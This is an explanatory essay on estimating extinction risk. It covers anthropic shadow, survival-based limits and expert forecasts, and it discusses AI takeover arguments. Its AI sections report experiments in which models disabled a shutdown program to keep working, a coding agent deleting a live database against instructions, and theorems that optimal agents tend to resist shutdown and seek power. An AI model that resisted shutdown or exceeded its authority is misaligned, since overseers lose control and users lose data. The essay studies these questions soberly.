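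Asteroids show how much studying a threat directly can change a risk estimate. Kilometre-sized asteroids hit the Earth once every 500,000 years on average, which suggests a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact in any given century. Astronomers have now found the paths of 95% of these asteroids, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. If astronomers had found one on course for the Earth, the estimate would have risen, even though humanity's age would have been the same.

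### Catastrophes that leave no survivors

Everyone who studies this record lives on a planet where people survived, so nobody can find traces of a catastrophe that would have prevented their own existence. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the record therefore understates the danger. It calls the possible histories hidden in this way the anthropic shadow.

Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of 2,000 such planets, 1,000 have an eruption, and intelligent life survives on 100 of them. The other 1,000 have no eruption and stay inhabited. Only 100 of the 1,100 inhabited planets, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records.

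The factor grows without limit as the eruptions become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to Piet Hut and Martin Rees's argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for some 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues answer that nobody would be here to notice if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth.

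Survivorship bias probably affects estimates for hazards that could have killed our ancestors, have an uncertain frequency, and are studied mainly through traces on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth helps to avoid this bias. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, because those explosions would not have killed our ancestors. Craters on the Moon could also help, although most of the large ones date from an unusual period about four billion years ago and the rest are hard to date.

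Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that 5.5 is the wrong figure to use. It is the number of eruptions survivors should expect to find when they already know the true chance of an eruption, but they need to estimate that chance from the number they have found.

Suppose one theory puts the chance of an eruption in each period at one half, and another puts it at one in eleven. People on a planet have survived eleven periods and find traces of one eruption. Their chance of surviving any given eruption was 10%.

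| Evidence | Theory it favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People have survived eleven periods | Rare eruptions | 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find one eruption | Frequent eruptions | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | Rare eruptions | 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Survivors would quite often find a single eruption even if eruptions were frequent. But if eruptions were frequent, there would hardly ever be any survivors, and the first row more than makes up for the second. In general, the chance of surviving a history with *k* eruptions in *n* periods is

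$$\binom nk p^k(1-p)^{n-k}q^k$$

where *p* is the chance of an eruption and *q* the chance of surviving one. The factor $q^k$ is the same whatever *p* is, so it cancels from every likelihood ratio. People can then estimate *p* from the observed frequency, just as they would estimate the bias of a coin from a series of tosses.

Thomas argues that survival counts as evidence even though nobody on Earth could have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. She studies the Earth's history and can obviously treat the long survival of its inhabitants as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate.

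Survivorship bias does weaken evidence in other cases. Suppose a researcher looks for hundred-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. But if he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, that would be strong evidence that the diet is healthy. Nobody picked the Earth by looking for a planet with survivors, so the claim that our survival is like that of the first group needs an argument.

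The sampling assumption could supply one. Suppose there are so many planets that some have survivors under either theory, and people reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone whose planet has lasted eleven periods. The evidence in the first row of the table then drops out, leaving only the 3.9 to 1 in favour of frequent eruptions. Adding the self-indication assumption restores the factor of 281, because many more people have such a history if eruptions are rare. Thomas prefers to match belief to known chances in ordinary situations without relying on a theory about observers. That seems sensible for volcanoes, but he accepts that the choice is contentious.

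Recent work hasn't settled whether survival counts as evidence. With a single planet, the method that Brewer and colleagues apply to birth ranks treats survival as evidence, as Thomas thinks it should. With enough planets, someone with the same history almost certainly exists on either theory, so whether survival counts depends on which observers their selection step includes. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues more generally that a fact can be evidence even if nobody could have observed its opposite. A selection effect explains why nobody sees a lifeless world, but it doesn't explain why a world with life exists. The paper grants that its argument fails for readers who treat their own existence as background knowledge.

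The blog post *Against Anthropic Shadow* had also concluded that the simple estimate is probably sound, though its author worried about disagreeing with so many capable people.

### Whether the survival limit needs correcting

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limit against the anthropic shadow. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, so that any humans able to study fossils would find a long past behind them. In their simplest model, this development has the same small probability of happening each year. However small that probability is, the limit of 1 in 14,000 rises by a factor of only about 1.2.

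The effect is small because a species at high risk of extinction has little time to develop science. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years but would need a million years on average to develop science. The few that succeed must do so within about 1,000 years, so they look back on a much shorter history than humans do.

The limit fails if development always takes almost exactly 200,000 years, because every human scientist would then find a past of about that length, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed delay implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied widely.

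Thomas thinks that the limit needs no correction even with a fixed delay. The models treat humanity's success in becoming scientific as background, when it is itself evidence of a low risk. Let *T* be the lifetime of the species, *S* the time it needs to develop science, and $F_S(t)$ the chance that it has done so by time *t* if it survives. The chance of everything people have observed is then

$$P(T\ge t\ge S\mid\mu)=F_S(t)\,e^{-\mu t}$$

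The first factor doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, so it cancels, which restores the original limits. This is the same correction as in the volcano example, and it is convincing to anyone who accepts that Jack and Jill should agree.

Sometimes the dispute makes little practical difference. Max Tegmark and Bostrom set an upper limit on the rate of cosmic events that would destroy all nearby planets. They used the Earth's late formation rather than its survival, since observers would usually live on older planets if such events were common. They ruled out rates above about one event per 2.5 billion years at the 95% confidence level. Thomas gets a limit of one per 4.5 billion years by counting the Earth's survival directly.

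### Threats newer than the record

Everything so far concerns dangers that have stayed the same or declined. The survival calculation also works if the risk has varied, but it limits only the average risk over the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of the past 200,000 years, and the calculation could easily miss a high risk over so short a time.

The same formula shows how little those 81 years can exclude. A constant yearly risk of 2.8% since 1945 would have given humanity a 10% chance of reaching 2026:

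$$e^{-0.028\times 81}\approx 0.10$$

Surviving 81 years at an annual extinction risk of 2.8% is about as likely as surviving 200,000 years at an annual risk of 1 in 87,000. If we reject a level of risk only when it would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, the record since 1945 excludes only annual risks above about 16%. An annual risk just under 2.8% would still mean a 94% probability of extinction within a century.

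In the earlier example, the dangerous world has a risk of 20% per century and the safe one has a risk of 0.1%. If those risks began in 1945, the chance of surviving until now is about 83% in the dangerous world and 99.9% in the safe one. Survival therefore favours the safe world by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and raising that ratio to ten would take more than a thousand years of survival. The natural limit is correct in both worlds, but it doesn't cover the weapons that make one of them dangerous.

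Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* describes a case in which good evidence from familiar conditions misled people about new ones. In 1940, *Scientific American* published a reassuring article about nuclear chain reactions. A French experiment with uranium under water had started one, but the neutrons from the split atoms moved too fast to split many others, and the reaction died out. The French physicists warned that chain reactions might die out only in the conditions of their experiment. According to the article, most scientists thought it very likely that they would die out in general.

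The Manhattan Project began two years later. Engineers learned to slow the neutrons, which made reactors possible, and to use material that fast neutrons could split, which made bombs possible. Nothing was wrong with the experiment. Sandberg thinks such evidence supports a claim of safety only if nobody can change the conditions, the result extends smoothly to new conditions, or the danger depends on the thing that seems impossible. Neither of the first two was true in 1940.

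Some new technologies do pass his second test. Cosmic rays collide at much higher energies than particles in any planned collider, so a more extreme version of the experiment has already happened naturally, which is not true of nuclear war. The dispute about the anthropic shadow is over whether the Earth's survival of those collisions counts as evidence.

Modern conditions can also make old dangers worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk analyst Seth Baum's warning that the survival limit leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation. A government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, or air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The limit is still of some use in checking claims about these dangers. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to explain how modern conditions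 made it at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural causes together used to be.

Entirely new threats have no such starting point. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Kennedy's figure was the judgement of someone with unusually good information, and the one in a thousand is an assumption. Researchers can model how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. Different teams disagree about the result, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, and the fossil record cannot be used to check which team is right.

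## Expert forecasts and reasoned arguments about AI

Humanity's long survival is almost no evidence about dangers that are only a few decades old, so estimating their probability requires models, arguments and expert judgement. These estimates do consider actual threats, but that alone does not answer the unchanged-estimate objection, because an estimate can vary from one threat to another without measuring the risk of any of them. Critics asked for calibration and discrimination from Gott's rule, and it is fair to ask the same of experts. Advanced AI is an especially hard case, because nothing like an AI-caused extinction has ever happened and many researchers consider AI the greatest danger.

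### How researchers arrive at a number

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, including how easily new information can change the result. The uncertainty criterion is how well the method expresses doubt and corrects for bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group could use it, and utility is whether the results help people choose policies and explain them to others.

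| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, mainly doomsday arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Panels whose members share reasons and revise | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
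| Diagrams of how failures combine (fault trees) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Large scientific models adapted to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |

The doomsday arguments do worst on every criterion except ease of use, but Beard and colleagues still see a role for them in setting priors. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm because later evidence corrects it, but evidence about extinction is so sparse that the answer may depend mainly on the prior. That is a good reason to want better priors, but it doesn't show that these arguments supply them, since Gott's rule gives very different answers when applied to years and to births.

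Studying a particular threat doesn't guarantee agreement either. Two teams estimated the chance that research on influenza viruses would start a pandemic, using the same simple model of a laboratory infection followed by a failure to contain it. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

About 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Beard and colleagues recommend structured panels for this subject, in which experts see one another's reasons before giving a final estimate. Their ratings are informal judgements about how people produce and use estimates. None of the four criteria measures how often the estimates turned out to be right.

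### Three ways to justify a probability

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must give a justification that does not rest on speculation.

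The first way to estimate a risk is inductive, from the record of similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They accept that every comparison is imperfect and that the ones for AI are worse only in degree, so the record of past technologies might still be weak evidence, though nobody has a good way to tell how weak.

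The second way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a model of how the world works. Sherlock Holmes once put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he had worked out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel and knew which were left. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids in a similar way. Astronomers can infer the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory connecting advances in AI with extinction.

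That leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and argue that they only let forecasters avoid explaining themselves. In geopolitics, forecasters have earned trust through a good record on other questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this could work for very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event they are asked about. The first always states it. The second does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case they say 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly between zero and one, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tiny risks is undetectable.

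The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels and roughly a hundred thousand questions are enough. Far fewer are needed if all the questions concern unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 460 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if the forecaster were right, there would be only a 1% chance of that. Overestimates of this kind are therefore detectable in principle, but it is hard to find several hundred independent events that resemble extinction by AI closely enough for the result to apply to it.

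Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, partly because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a sound principle for governments, but it cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

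### Declining to state a probability

Leaving AI development unrestricted is also a decision. In the earlier example, the programme to remove the risk of extinction was worth buying only if that risk was above 5%. An official who rejects it because nobody knows the probability makes the same choice as one who is confident that the risk is below 5%, so the decision still depends on a probability, even if the official never states one. Beard and colleagues similarly think that choosing which dangers to work on first requires some way of comparing their size.

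Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good "even if the risk is negligible". A reader commenting on their essay asked why the policies should not also have to do some good if the risk is high. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk. It is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

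This reply shows that a decision needs at least a rough comparison between the risk and some threshold, but it doesn't improve the available numbers. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, compares estimates of extinction risk with a guess at the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked up the population still knows it is between ten thousand and a few billion, and a guess conveys that knowledge. A small probability has no such natural lower limit. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might offer 5% for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years because anything lower would sound overconfident, but geological evidence suggests about 1 in 14,000.

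It can also be unclear whether a probability describes the risk with or without efforts to prevent it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and then work out how much a defence would help. AI has no such baseline, because the people who create the danger also try to make their products controllable in the ordinary course of business. A 5% forecast that already assumes a great deal of safety work does not measure how much that work reduces the risk.

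### From most goals to danger

The best-known deductive argument about AI starts from what almost any goal would require. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed it in the years around 2010. A simple version has four premises:

- People will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods and plan well enough to get around obstacles.
- For most goals, such a system would do better with more resources, and worse if someone switched it off or changed its goal.
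- Developers will not reliably give these systems goals that rule out seizing resources or resisting people.
- Some of the systems will be able to overcome people's efforts to stop them.

If all four premises are true, advanced AI is dangerous even if nobody builds it to do harm. Only the second can be defended by reasoning alone, because the other three are about actual machines and the people who make them.

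Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the second premise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified case, a system can accept being switched off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If goals assign random values to the ten outcomes, staying on is best for nine goals in ten. If staying on offers 999 outcomes instead of nine, it is best for 99.9% of goals. The theorem covers a wide class of environments with certain symmetries and doesn't require every goal to be equally likely.

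Like the arithmetic of Bayes' theorem, this proof doesn't depend on any facts about real computers, and that is no reason to distrust it. Using it to predict what a real system will probably do is less reliable, because that step treats the system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, much as the birth-rank argument does with a person's rank. The prediction also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. If they count the nine outcomes in which the system stays on as a single outcome, only half of all goals favour staying on.

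In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines how far random goals would lead an AI to behave as Bostrom describes. He finds a tendency to preserve one's own goals and keep options open, but no general tendency to acquire resources. He thinks these results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

A more basic criticism is that developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems on examples and rewards, which makes some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others. In a 2024 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out that the same style of counting gives a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. Of all the ways a network could fit its training examples, vastly more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. The number of possible outcomes is therefore a poor guide to which one training will produce.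 The theorem also concerns systems that choose perfectly, which no trained system does, and Turner himself has since warned against relying on it to predict how trained systems behave.

Defenders have tried to close this gap. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many systems that choose imperfectly. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), consider only the goals that would have earned the rewards a system received in training. Most of those goals still give the system reason to avoid shutdown in a new situation, because the training rewards do not determine how much it values what it meets there. But their proof assumes that the system's goal is chosen at random from this smaller set, the kind of assumption Belrose and Pope reject. The formal work makes a tendency to resist shutdown plausible, but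 experiments are needed to find out how common it is among real systems.

### What AI systems have done so far

There is now evidence about the first premise. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would take. In April 2026, the longest tasks that any system completed 80% of the time took an expert about 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is good evidence that systems are getting better at long tasks, though software tasks with clear goals are easier to score than most things people do.

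Experiments also bear on the second and third premises. Researchers at Palisade Research gave AI systems simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), they report that several systems sometimes disabled the shutdown program to keep working, even when instructed not to interfere with it. How often this happened depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025, and the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing. They suspect that the systems resisted because they were confused about which instruction mattered more, not because they had a drive to survive.

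AI systems have also exceeded their instructions outside the laboratory. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a business's live database although its user had told it to make no changes. The incident was not a staged test, so it is useful evidence that developers cannot yet rely on such agents to stay within their authority. However, deleting a database is very different from seeking power, and the agent gained nothing by it.

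Such cases alone do not determine the probability that AI will cause extinction, which also depends on how likely they would be if it never will. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 5% and thinks that incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if AI will eventually cause extinction. If they think the chance was 60% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and their estimate rises to about 7%. If they think it was 20% otherwise, their estimate rises to about 19%. The incidents can't show which figure is right, because new technologies often fail in small ways before engineers make them reliable, and dangerous ones might fail in the same ways.

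Even a much longer list of incidents wouldn't settle how likely extinction is. Titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, with larger attacks steadily rarer. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a chance of about three in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the largest attacks in the data killed several orders of magnitude fewer people than extinction would, and a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times lower.

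### Multiplying the premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used an argument of this kind to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe. He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building capable, goal-directed AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
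| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This leads to humanity losing control permanently | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

He has since raised his estimate to more than 10%. Because the steps are separate, a critic can accept five of them and dispute the sixth, and it is clear which steps new evidence about what AI systems can do would affect. In this respect the estimate is clearly better than one that ignores threats. But few people could defend a figure like 40% against 30% or 50%, and changes of that size greatly affect the result. Raising each probability by ten percentage points, with a limit of 100%, brings the combined probability to about 13%, and lowering each by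 ten brings it to 1.6%.

Multiplying probabilities can also make an estimate too low. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and Titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to overlook how closely the stages were connected. A candidate who does unexpectedly well at one stage is probably stronger than people thought and should do better at the next. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which is the right way to allow for such connections, but it is hard to estimate a probability by imagining that four surprising things have already happened.

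### The existential-risk tournament

If arguments depend so much on judgement, it helps to know whose judgement is good. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chance of various disasters. Of these, 89 were experts, most of them specialists in one of the dangers, and 80 were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. Participants discussed their reasons in teams and could earn money by persuading others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the main results, and Narayanan and Kapoor add how widely opinions about AI varied.

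| Estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Range of the middle half of estimates for AI | 0.25% to 12% | Near zero to 1% |

The first three rows are medians. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to do so for the others, which suggests that the estimates reflected general outlook as well as knowledge of particular threats.

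Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. In comments on the announcement, some participants gave a more mundane explanation, saying that reading other people's hasty notes was tiring and that replies could take more than a week.

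The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to skill. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter reports that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate may therefore not be typical of people who study AI.

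How the institute asked the question may have mattered even more. In a separate survey, college-educated members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. An institute employee commented that the tournament's participants were probably less easily swayed, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but even a far smaller effect would be larger than the gap between the groups.

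### Scores on near-term questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that experts answering in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't clearly beat the second rule.

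Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. A system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On three other tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Together, the four results would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but unexpectedly rapid progress in the same kind of system probably explains all four, so the real ratio is much lower. Superforecasters came closer on the price of hydrogen from renewable electricity and on the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, where both groups expected too much progress.

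The institute had hoped to use accuracy on such questions to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards high or low risk.

Even a stronger correlation would have been of limited use. The tournament set its questions in advance and compared people with simple alternatives, which makes it a better test than most tests of Gott's rule. But it also needed near-term questions on which people with different views about extinction expected different answers. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the results will do little to show which group is right.

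The success of the no-change rule shows another weakness. If applied every year to humanity's survival, the rule would be right until the year humanity went extinct. Many of the tournament's questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters who expected little change did well, but extinction would be an unprecedented change. Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' accuracy falls considerably on questions more than a year ahead, and they see no obvious way to tell how success on short-term questions relates to success on long-term ones.

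Accuracy on near-term questions is therefore not enough to check an estimate of extinction risk. A forecaster with a terrible record deserves less trust, and a large group deserves more than most individuals, but neither fact is enough to determine whether the risk from AI is 3% or 0.38%. More questions will resolve in 2030, including some about how quickly AI develops.

Questions about smaller AI disasters would be more relevant to existential risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. This forecast will be easier to check than one about extinction, but the two groups nearly agree, so the result will do little to show which group was right about extinction.

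The same survey asked experts to imagine different rates of progress up to 2030. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These are not estimates of extinction, but unlike an estimate from Gott's rule, they depend on how fast AI progresses. Near-term results can help people judge whether progress is slow or rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and considers only these two scenarios should put the overall risk at 3.6% if they give rapid progress a 20% chance. If faster advances than they expected lead them to raise that chance to 50%, they should raise their estimate of the overall risk to 6%. Results like those from the Mathematical Olympiad can justify such a change, but they cannot show whether the 2% and 10% figures are right.
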